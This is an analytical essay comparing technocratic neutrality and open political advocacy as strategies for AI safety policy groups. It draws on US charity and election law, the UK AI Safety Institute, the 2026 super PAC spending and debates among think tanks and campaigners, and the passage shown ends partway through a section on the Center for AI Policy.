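# Technocratic Neutrality and Open Advocacy as Strategies for AI Policy Groups

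## What the choice is and why AI policy groups face it

Groups that try to influence how governments regulate artificial intelligence tend to work in one of two ways. Some act as technical advisers, who write analysis, answer officials' questions and try to keep the trust of every party. Others practice open advocacy, pressing publicly for particular policies by campaigning, lobbying or spending money on elections. The groups range from university research centers to protest organizations and political committees, and they often agree on much of the policy but disagree about method. The debate over method, and the evidence on it, are mostly American. Groups in London or Brussels face a similar choice under different rules.

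Suppose the director of a small research group gets two requests in the same week. A Republican senator's staff want a briefing on a bill that would require developers to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before releasing it. A Democrat running for the House, who talks about AI safety at campaign events, wants the group's endorsement.

The briefing commits the group to very little, but the endorsement is public and gives the senator's staff something new to weigh when they read the group's work. The staff usually can't check whether a given test would detect a dangerous capability, so their trust in the advice depends partly on their trust in the group. If the group has just helped a Democratic campaign, they may wonder whether its advice has another purpose, and they may stop sharing early drafts of bills. These reactions are not certain, and a director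 who turns the campaign down gives up possible benefits. If the group endorses the candidate and the candidate wins, it has an ally in the House, and other members may notice that supporting AI safeguards brings help at election time.

Until recently, few groups concerned with AI risk had to choose between neutrality and open advocacy. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, they worked mostly behind the scenes, taking safety jobs at AI companies, advising governments or joining think tanks. The results included President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Then in August 2025, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who don't. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums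 on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Groups that had relied on briefings now faced opponents who could spend heavily to unseat legislators who took the groups' advice.

### Arguing for a policy and favoring a party

People sometimes call a group "neutral" without saying what it is neutral about. Policy neutrality means that the group doesn't argue for particular policies, while party neutrality means that it doesn't favor one party over another. An organization that lobbies both Republicans and Democrats for mandatory testing is neutral about party but not about policy. The opposite case is easier to miss. A research office that never recommends anything but sends its memos only to one party's members is neutral about policy but still favors that party.

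With the two questions apart, it is possible to place four postures on a scale, from the least committed to the most.

A neutral adviser offers technical analysis to all parties and avoids campaigns, endorsements and election spending. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, publishes research on AI for officials of either party and backs no candidates. A neutral adviser can still reach conclusions about a bill, such as finding that a test named in it doesn't measure what the sponsors think it measures. Complete policy neutrality is therefore rare, and most groups that claim to be neutral mean that they treat the evidence fairly and both parties evenly.

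Issue advocacy means openly promoting a policy to politicians of any party without backing candidates. PauseAI US, for example, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI but is careful to stay neutral between parties. Its organizing director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that climate change had become politically polarized in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

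Electoral advocacy means spending money or effort to elect or defeat candidates, and a group can do it in both parties at once. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors stronger AI safeguards. It has ties to three political committees, of which one supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one is bipartisan (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The group first asks candidates where they stand. In early 2026 it was preparing a questionnaire for people running for Congress, governor and attorney general, covering transparency, child protection, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state rules (Axios, *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, 2026). By then the Republican committee was already running advertisements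 for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Leading the Future, which is on the other side of the regulation question, also has one Republican and one Democratic affiliate.

Partisan alignment means working mainly with and for one party, so that the group's success depends on the party's. Innovation Council Action is close to a pure example. It exists to support the Trump administration's approach to AI regulation, and its leader, Taylor Budowich, is a longtime Trump adviser, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

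Electoral advocacy in both parties is the hardest step on this scale to classify, because it is neutral only across all the races taken together, while a politician encounters it in a single race. A Republican incumbent who has just faced a month of hostile advertisements will take little comfort in the same network's support for a Republican two states away. Whether such a group counts as party-neutral therefore depends on who is judging, and the legislators whose judgment matters most have the least reason to consider all the races.

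### What US law allows

American law regulates these activities according to the legal form of the organization that carries them out. Three forms matter here. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, oversees two of them, which are named after paragraphs of the tax code. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) oversees the third, the super PAC.

| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Super PAC |
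|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on bills | Within limits | Without limit; may be the main activity | Outside its purpose |
| Supporting or opposing candidates | Never | Yes, but not as the main activity | Without limit, if independent of candidates and parties |
| Donors | May deduct gifts from taxable income | No deduction; names can stay private | No deduction; the committee reports names to the FEC |

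Most think tanks and university centers are charities or parts of charities, so they cannot endorse candidates. Charities are "absolutely prohibited" from taking part in a campaign for or against any candidate, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. The ban covers money as well as spoken and written statements on the organization's behalf, and a charity that breaks it can lose its tax exemption. Charities may still hold candidate forums and publish voter guides, provided these don't favor any candidate. A charity could therefore put the same AI questions to every candidate and publish the answers, whereas Public First Action can use the answers to decide whom to help.

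Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, added the ban to a tax bill in 1954. Two churches and two religious nonprofits have sued to overturn it. In March 2026 a federal court in Texas dismissed the case without ruling on the merits, and the plaintiffs appealed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026). The Justice Department, which is formally defending the suit, has told the appeals court that it largely agrees with the plaintiffs, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). The guidance that the Treasury and the IRS plan to issue concerns houses of worship, so it wouldn't help an AI think tank. The Free Speech Fairness Act, a pending bill, might help, because its text isn't limited to churches. It would let a charity make statements about candidates in the ordinary course of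 its work if they cost next to nothing.

Lobbying is different, since charities may do some. Under the default rule, in force since 1934, lobbying may form "no substantial part" of what a charity does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity*. That wording is vague enough to make cautious directors even more cautious. A charity can choose a numerical test instead. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, it may then spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget for charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A group with a $2 million budget can spend $250,000 on lobbying, and one with $10 million can spend $650,000. Budgets of $17 million or more reach the ceiling, so the largest institutes can spend the smallest share of their budgets on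 lobbying. A charity that overspends in one year pays a tax of 25% on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over four years may lose its tax exemption.

For charities that choose the numerical test, the definition of lobbying determines which spending counts toward the limit, and it is narrower than many people assume. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a message to a legislator or an aide is lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Specific legislation includes a proposal not yet introduced, if the charity supports or opposes it. A message to the public is lobbying only if it meets both conditions and also encourages people to act, for instance by telling them to call their senator. Explaining to Senate staff how developers test models, without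 referring to specific legislation, is not lobbying. Neither is sending an agency detailed suggestions for the rules it is writing under an existing law.

The senator's request in the example concerns a bill, so if the director's briefing takes a view on it, the briefing will count against the lobbying budget unless an exception applies. One exception covers technical advice given in response to a written request, but the request must come from a legislative body, a committee or a subcommittee. The regulation describes a case in which a single senator's aide writes to a charity for more information. The charity's reply takes a view on a bill, and it falls outside this exception.

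The remaining exception, for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", allows such work to argue for a position as long as it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The Code of Federal Regulations gives examples involving pesticides. A report that covers the costs and benefits both of using pesticides and of giving them up qualifies even if it concludes that lawmakers should act promptly, but a fact sheet that cites only the experiments supporting its side does not. A balanced study may even support a pending bill and name the undecided senators on the committee, but it loses the exception if it tells readers to write to those senators. The charity must also avoid sending the work only to people interested in one side of the issue.

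A charity can be "nonpartisan" in this legal sense and still hold opinions on policy. It can publish a report that favors mandatory testing of frontier AI and brief both parties on it, without any of the spending counting toward its lobbying limit. Directors who keep silent about bills because they believe charity law requires it are often giving up more than they have to. They may still have good strategic reasons for silence, but those need a separate defense.

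The rules for a 501(c)(4) are looser. According to the IRS, it may lobby as its primary activity and may take part in political campaigns as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. A super PAC has the most freedom in elections. The FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs* lists individuals, corporations and unions among the donors that may give it unlimited amounts for independent spending.

### Why one organization often has two legal arms

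Donors like deductions, and private foundations find it easiest to give to charities, so research money is easiest to raise through a 501(c)(3). Lobbying beyond the limit requires a 501(c)(4), as does endorsing a candidate. Many policy organizations therefore set up both, with separate accounts and often overlapping staff. The Supreme Court pointed to this arrangement when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). The Court reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidize lobbying through the tax system, without silencing anyone, and that the organization that sued could go back to running a charity for its other work and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. Groups also have a reason to create the 501(c)(4) early because, as the IRS warns, a charity that loses its status through too much lobbying can't then become one.

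The separation doesn't fully protect the charity. If the advocacy arm mails the charity's report to 10,000 people and asks them to write to Congress, the IRS may count the report as lobbying by the charity, including what the charity spent on it in the six months before the mailing. Charities usually protect themselves by distributing the report widely for purposes other than lobbying, either beforehand or at the same time.

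A group's legal form also does not settle how outsiders see it. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that has passed money to super PACs. The AI company Anthropic has given it $40 million in two gifts, on the condition that none of the money is used to influence any candidate's election, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the July gift. Bloomberg Government nevertheless covered the first gift under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The headline was wrong about the terms, but a Senate aide who has read only the headline will probably not ask which account paid for what. The mistake is also understandable, because money reserved for public education leaves a group free to spend its other donors' money on elections. By the end of September 2026, Public First Action had supplied about $7.9 million of the $8.4 million that its Republican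 committee had raised, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*.

### A short timeline

- Autumn 2023: Senate leaders hold closed forums where researchers, executives and campaigners brief senators of both parties. President Biden signs his executive order on AI in October, and Britain hosts the first AI safety summit in November.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds the order.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches. The Public First network follows some months later to oppose it.
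- February 2026: Anthropic makes its first $20 million gift to Public First Action.
- Spring and summer 2026: the two networks spend $50.7 million on primary elections, $21.3 million of it for or against one House candidate, Alex Bores of New York, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.
- November 2026: the midterm elections take place. Crypto and AI super PACs have together spent $250 million, and most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates, as White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reported.

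## The case for staying a trusted neutral adviser

Supporters of neutral advising argue that governments need outside expertise. Few officials understand frontier AI well enough to judge what companies and campaigners tell them about it, and those who do have to keep updating their knowledge. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ben Garfinkel, the think tank's director, describes expertise in government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce" and adds that decision-makers often lack basic information about what current systems can do. An outsider who can explain in an hour what a safety test measures, and where it fails, is very useful to a Senate aide who also covers three other subjects.

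The aide has to take much of that explanation on trust, which is easier when the outsider isn't working to defeat the aide's party. Either party may also be in power when the important decisions come up. Britain's Conservatives lost office in July 2024, and the Democrats left the White House six months later. A group that only one party trusts can do little while the other governs. In Washington, lasting legislation usually needs support from both parties, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and one party rarely holds that many seats. Support from both parties matters less in Britain, where a government with a majority can pass a bill alone, though the next government can repeal it.

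Neutrality is also easier to give up than to regain. A reputation for fairness takes years of briefings to build, and a single endorsement may end it. A neutral group can still endorse a candidate next year, but a group that endorsed one this year can't expect the other party to forget it. So a director who is unsure which strategy works better has a reason to stay neutral for now, since that keeps both available. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, because it appeals even to people who doubt the rest. It assumes that taking sides greatly reduces a group's credibility, which researchers have tested in experiments discussed below. It also assumes that there is time to wait. Keeping an option open for a decade is worth very little to someone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years.

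Some supporters of neutrality think AI policy groups should also avoid taking positions on subjects unrelated to AI. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but her listeners begin to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

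### What insiders gained in 2023

The main success supporters can cite comes from Britain. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, took up the question of whether AI might threaten human survival. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed him on it (New Statesman, 2026). Sunak's government created a Frontier AI Taskforce to bring technical specialists into the civil service "at start-up speed". In its first progress report, the taskforce announced that Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, would be its research director, and that David Krueger of Cambridge would help plan its research before an international summit that autumn.

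At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, although Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, noted that Sunak offered few details. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, pointed out that concrete announcements had not been guaranteed. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. Transformer credits the British institute with recruiting top technical staff from leading AI companies to test models, and with prompting other countries to set up similar bodies. In Brussels, safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies pressed for transparency rules and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, included both.

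Advisers won most of this through meetings, reports and job applications, but it is harder to establish how much of it they owed to neutrality. ChatGPT had appeared a year before the summit, and politicians were looking for something to say about AI. The prime minister listened to Hassabis, who runs an AI company and so was hardly a disinterested outsider. Some people did not regard the other advisers as neutral either. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of existential risk often drew attention away from the harms that companies were already causing. It cites a Politico article by Laurie Clarke, "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans", whose headline shows that the advisers had acquired a public label without running a campaign.

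### What became of the gains

Official interest in AI safety faded within about fifteen months. Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, illustrates this with the names of the summits. Bletchley was the "AI Safety Summit", and the Paris summit in early 2025 was the "AI Action Summit". In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." By late 2025, according to Transformer, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the AI Act.

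On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the British AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and says it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a turn away from regulation. The center kept its job of testing models under voluntary agreements with companies.

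People disagreed about how much the British change mattered. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from the original mandate. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn toward military and national security uses.

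In Britain, people who worry mainly about catastrophic risks kept most of what they had gained, while people who worry about bias lost their place on the agenda. A Conservative government built the AI Safety Institute and a Labour one kept it, which is the kind of durability that supporters of neutrality promise. Biden's executive order on AI depended on one president and lasted fifteen months. Supporters can fairly say that the gains survived where officials of both parties found them useful, but when governments lost interest, the insiders had no voters to call on.

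Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposes three things advisers can do in such periods. They can keep trying to persuade officials and the public. They can also look for measures that both reduce AI risks and serve the government's existing goals, such as using AI to speed up vaccine development or preparing for an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure. Whittlestone insists that these measures must genuinely serve both aims, because advisers who disguise safety policies as something else lose their integrity. Finally, advisers can draft regulation that no minister wants today, so that it is ready if an accident or a startling new capability changes political attitudes.

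When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, organized its advice around trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing for change (IAPS, 2025). An administration hostile to the word "safety" could use all of this advice.

### Leicht's argument against a mass movement

By mid-2025, some safety advocates had concluded that advising was failing and that they needed public pressure. Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that an AI safety movement would damage the experts and probably end up serving other causes.

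Leicht argues that complicated arguments about losing control of AI won't fill a movement alone, so organizers will have to draw on stronger feelings about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general. People who join for those reasons will want results on those issues. Safety advocates will have trouble holding them to the original purpose, because safety policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement founded a few years earlier might have demanded a halt at the level of GPT-4, or special rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Leicht considers both demands unworkable by 2025. A small group of specialists can drop a demand when the facts change, but members of a mass movement often feel betrayed when that happens.

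Progress in reducing AI risk is also hard to see. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. The risk of an AI catastrophe can't be counted that way, so leaders who want to change course have no similar evidence to show their members. Leicht expects more popular, related causes to take over the movement, especially since the 2028 presidential election is likely to be populist. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with some AI regulation that does little about the most serious risks.

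A protest movement would damage expert groups by association. Most people know little about AI safety, so a protest that makes the news will shape their idea of the whole field. Opponents will use the movement's worst moments against researchers who had no part in them, and shared funders will make the two easy to link. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching how safety funding relates to policy advocacy, and readily dismissed input they could trace to the field's major donors. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate, and Leicht doubts it would here.

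Leicht thinks existing public support could also suffer. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, after figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, opposed it. In Leicht's account, this opposition persuaded senators because they thought it reflected a real public mood. If safety funders had organized the opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have called it manufactured.

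Leicht partly acknowledges a weakness in his forecast. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, and the senators didn't dismiss the opposition because of its involvement. Leicht explains this by saying that PauseAI's contribution was tiny next to Bannon's. He may be right, but then the episode can't show what a large movement would do. A British case is also evidence against his forecast. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, yet researchers at Social Change Lab told Transformer that it raised the profile of home insulation and that more moderate groups then won policy changes.

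Leicht wants only some groups to be neutral advisers. He also recommends small organizations that each speak for one constituency on one issue, such as Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. He expects these groups to supply political clout. Under his approach, expert groups can stay neutral, but they depend on others to campaign.

### Keeping the issue away from the parties

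Even a well-run campaign could do harm if it made support for AI safety a sign of loyalty to one party. Supporters of neutrality often explain this danger with a framework from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones.

In this framework, an issue can be in one of two states. In a closed policy subsystem, a small set of agencies, committees and interest groups handles it, mostly in technical language, and policy changes in small steps. In the macropolitical arena, party leaders and the public fight over it, and policy can change suddenly and drastically. A disaster, a social movement, or press coverage that recasts the issue as a moral question can push it from the first state into the second.

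American politicians used to treat gun control largely as a matter of crime prevention. At a 1977 convention in Cincinnati, members of the National Rifle Association shifted the organization's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and gun control became a mark of party identity. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others let courts take guns from people they judge dangerous. By contrast, officials treated protecting the ozone layer as a technical problem. The evidence of damage was clear, and industry helped work out the solution.

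For AI, the fear is that one party will make opposition to safeguards part of its identity and then remove them whenever it governs. The recommended precautions against this are for advisers to brief both parties regularly, give early access to journalists of different political leanings, and stay on neutral terms with researchers who study bias in AI, a subject many Americans associate with the left. Companies could also report accidents to a confidential database, as American pilots do, so that experts advising different politicians work from the same facts.

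How harmful a party split would be depends on how much policy one thinks is necessary. Even on guns, large numbers in both parties support some rules, such as barring people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying weapons. A few modest AI rules might also survive a party conflict. People who believe that safety requires strict control over the most advanced models have more reason to worry about a split.

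The framework gives less support to quiet advising than its users tend to assume. Baumgartner's *Agendas and Instability* devotes a chapter to American nuclear power as a policy monopoly that formed and then collapsed. In its early decades, a small circle of officials, legislators and companies ran nuclear policy to promote the industry. Opponents gained influence when the circle broke open. Hudson's *Subsystem collapse* quotes Baumgartner and Jones's 1991 definition, under which such changes "enable interests not generally supportive of the involved industry to intrude". A closed subsystem for AI would also contain AI companies, which have more money and staff than any think tank. Keeping the subject quiet helps safety advisers only if they have enough influence inside the circle. And since closed subsystems tend to produce small steps, keeping the subject quiet also makes large changes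 less likely, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks they are urgent.

### How research groups practice neutrality

RAND has the strictest policy on advocacy of the four groups considered here. It tells prospective clients that it does not advocate "for specific policies or political outcomes", and that this ensures leaders can trust its work. Clients and funders largely choose its research topics. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown has similar rules. According to its *Funding Policy*, CSET does not lobby or advocate for policies, although its reports may include a researcher's assessment of which actions would improve security. Employees must disclose outside interests that might overlap with their work, and CSET reviews the register twice a year.

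IAPS and GovAI are neutral between political parties but much less neutral about policy. IAPS describes itself as nonpartisan in *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* and offers its work to Congress, the executive branch and industry. It also tells the government that export controls on advanced chips need additional measures and better enforcement. GovAI tries to be useful to successive governments. The speakers at its November 2025 discussion of the two years since Bletchley included Kanishka Narayan, a Labour minister, and Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI. GovAI lists former fellows and scholars at the conservative Heritage Foundation and at the Tony Blair Institute.

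The groups differ most over money. IAPS takes nothing from for-profit organizations. GovAI wrote the same rule into a policy before it became an independent charity, and the funders it names for 2025 are all philanthropic. CSET accepts corporate money. It lists Google's charitable arm among donors of $1 million to $10 million, and Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia have given smaller amounts. GovAI also has a recusal rule, which it needed because its founder, Allan Dafoe, chaired its advisory board while working at DeepMind. The rule bars people with a strong conflict of interest from taking part in a decision or offering an opinion on it.

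These rules deal with companies better than with foundations. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the only donor in CSET's top band of $10 million or more. It had supplied most of GovAI's money when GovAI wrote its policy, and it was still a funder in 2025. If officials judge groups by their donors, as Leicht reports, a think tank could take no company money and back no candidate and still look partisan to them. Some critics go further and claim that no expert counts as neutral any longer, but that would need separate evidence.

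A neutral group must also decide where to limit its even-handedness. According to *Our funding*, the Brussels think tank CFG refuses money from political parties and engages with representatives across the spectrum, except those whose positions encourage discrimination or infringe human rights. Many people would approve of that exception, but CFG has to make a political judgment each time it applies the exception.

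### Whether neutral advice can be demanding

Critics object that neutrality favors the status quo. Where no law requires AI companies to test their models, the companies decide for themselves whether to do so, and a group that declines to press for a law leaves that decision with them. Supporters reply that a group can be restrained in public and still ask for a great deal in private.

GovAI's published work gives the reply some support. Its researchers have proposed a new British regulator for advanced AI and outside reviews of whether companies keep their own safety commitments. They have also criticized companies' plans to relax safeguards when a competitor releases a riskier model. These proposals are demanding, and companies might well resist them. Outsiders can't assess what advisers say in private. GovAI holds some of its events under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants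 use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Privacy may let an adviser be blunt with a minister, but it also lets the minister ignore the advice without political consequences. An adviser who hopes to be invited back may also soften the advice in advance.

Privacy also has drawbacks for the advisers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field deliberately shut the public out by favoring long technical posts and closed meetings over the mainstream press. *Politics is an EA blindspot* describes a related problem in effective altruism, the movement that has supplied much of the field's money and staff. Its nonpartisan norms discourage public discussion of politics, so research that depends on understanding the political situation doesn't get done. Advisers who know a great deal about AI may therefore know too little about the government they are advising.

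The clearest case of demanding advice with practical force is the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which describes how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. GovAI's Markus Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drafting it. The drafters could ask a lot of companies because the Act had already imposed the obligations. Advisers in Washington have no comparable federal law to work from, and passing one would require enough votes in Congress.

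## The case for open advocacy

Supporters of open advocacy argue that a senator who has had three briefings on model testing already knows enough to support a testing law, and may still oppose it. Supporting the law angers companies that can pay for a hostile campaign, while opposing it carries no political risk if voters aren't paying attention. Another memo won't change those incentives, but votes, campaign money or public anger might. Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety "will never have more power than the industry's hard power in dollars" unless it finds allies among organized constituencies.

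Many experts share the worry about the industry's influence. When CFR, the American foreign policy institute, surveyed 350 of them about AI, they named regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, among their top concerns. In elections, though, the industry's side no longer spends the most. By early November 2026, super PACs that favor safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds had spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from the pro-industry side, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Those totals exclude lobbying, where the companies may well keep a large advantage.

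The claim that legislators already know enough is weaker, and some of the most committed advocates reject it.

### Campaigning across parties

ControlAI campaigns for binding regulation to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its strategy is called the Direct Institutional Plan. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, by the plan's originator, argues that most legislators have never heard of superintelligence or of the case that it could cause human extinction. ControlAI therefore sends them cold emails to get their attention, briefs them in person and then asks them to act. It spends little effort on persuasion because it expects legislators who understand the danger to want to avoid it.

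ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom in little more than a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign statement, although policy experts had warned the group that politicians weren't ready to hear about extinction. A critic who reviewed the supporters found that about 35 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, and the rest in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic also looked up five of the MPs at random and found that only one was speaking publicly about superintelligence.

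The signatures are good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't drive politicians away. They are weaker evidence that these politicians lacked only information, because signing a statement carries very little political risk for a legislator. Voting for a law that costs large companies money is harder, and such a vote would show whether legislators also need pressure from voters.

In the United States, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, also press for AI rules without tying themselves to one party. Their best argument is that voters in both parties want such rules, so they have little reason to alienate either party's members of Congress. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% of all respondents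 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

However, people who agree with a pollster about an issue may not base their vote on it. In 2025, only about 1% of Americans named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. AI mattered more to voters by the midterms. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though larger shares named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living.

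### Building a movement

Other advocates think professional campaigners can't apply enough pressure by themselves. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* compares the best policy that could pass under present conditions to a spiderweb in the path of a Boeing 747. On this view, a movement has to change those conditions until politicians treat a pause in AI development as a serious option.

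PauseAI is the clearest example. Its American branch has more than 15 local groups, which teach people to lobby their representatives. Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch, told Transformer that he takes hope from the campaign against slavery. A small committee of parliamentarians, lawyers, religious leaders and former slaves combined lobbying with a popular campaign, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. But the committee had formed twenty years earlier, and abolishing slavery itself took another three decades, which is too long to wait for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

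The most surprising shift to open advocacy came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has warned about superintelligence since well before ChatGPT. According to Transformer, its leaders long regarded persuading the public as a distraction. They have now turned to outreach, including a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at a San Francisco protest that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, so advocates still mostly lack the mass membership they hope for.

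Movement builders reply that a populist campaign is coming anyway, which is a good answer to people who fear one. The founder of a new group, Sapiens First, argues in *A political movement will save us from extinction* that safety advocates can only decide whether to help shape the campaign. McCoy similarly expects that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that the organized groups that show up will decide what the law contains. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that organized supporters could also defend a law after it passes.

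In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht sees no obvious way for public anger about AI to raise the political priority of rules for the most advanced models. He also doubts that safety advocates gain much by staying in a coalition whose main concern is present harms. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to ordinary people, accepts that the coalition will focus on other issues at first. He told Transformer that advocates must take "side roads" through people's worries about their children or a nearby data center. He and Leicht disagree mainly about whether this approach will advance frontier safety, and no AI movement has yet grown large enough to settle the question.

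Opponents also worry that open advocacy could lead to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer drew the opposite lesson, arguing that political organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism had not brought the violence one might have feared. A single attack is too little evidence for either view.

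### Joining one party

Advocates of partisan alignment argue that the parties have already divided over AI. The AI industry's loudest supporters have allied themselves with the right, while the left tends to distrust big business and support regulation. In their view, Democrats will therefore write most technology regulation and will listen mainly to groups inside their coalition. The AI safety field is too small to prevent this by choosing its words carefully, and if it stays outside the coalition, some other left-wing movement will lead on AI without it.

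The 2026 midterms strengthened this argument. In December, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), by Democratic House member Lori Trahan, argued that voters had backed AI guardrails and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The title reads almost as an invitation to work with the party. Some groups already work from the left. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action had warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation.

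Supporters of political alignment add that partisan efforts have produced many major American policies, and that even a minority party can win smaller administrative changes. One reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* thinks the AI safety field should have joined the left long ago. This reader believes an alliance would have made safety advocates warier of commercial motives, and that they would have opposed the AI companies from outside rather than taking jobs in them.

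These arguments come mostly from individuals and progressive organizations. The established AI safety groups tend to avoid them, and some evidence supports that choice. Of the 39 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, 18 were Republicans and 21 were Democrats. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory tests of frontier AI, although the Republican administration was taking the opposite approach.

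Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, describes the divisions within the parties as uneven, with pro-AI Democrats isolated and Republicans split. Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* claims that Republicans are far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. Even if that is wrong, a group that sides with the Democrats now gives up Republican allies it already has.

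### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to do in Washington what ControlAI does in London. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with tests by independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. It also drafted smaller bills on cybersecurity, protection for whistleblowers and planning for frontier AI. In two years its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional aides from both parties. They also endorsed two candidates for Congress, one of them a Republican.

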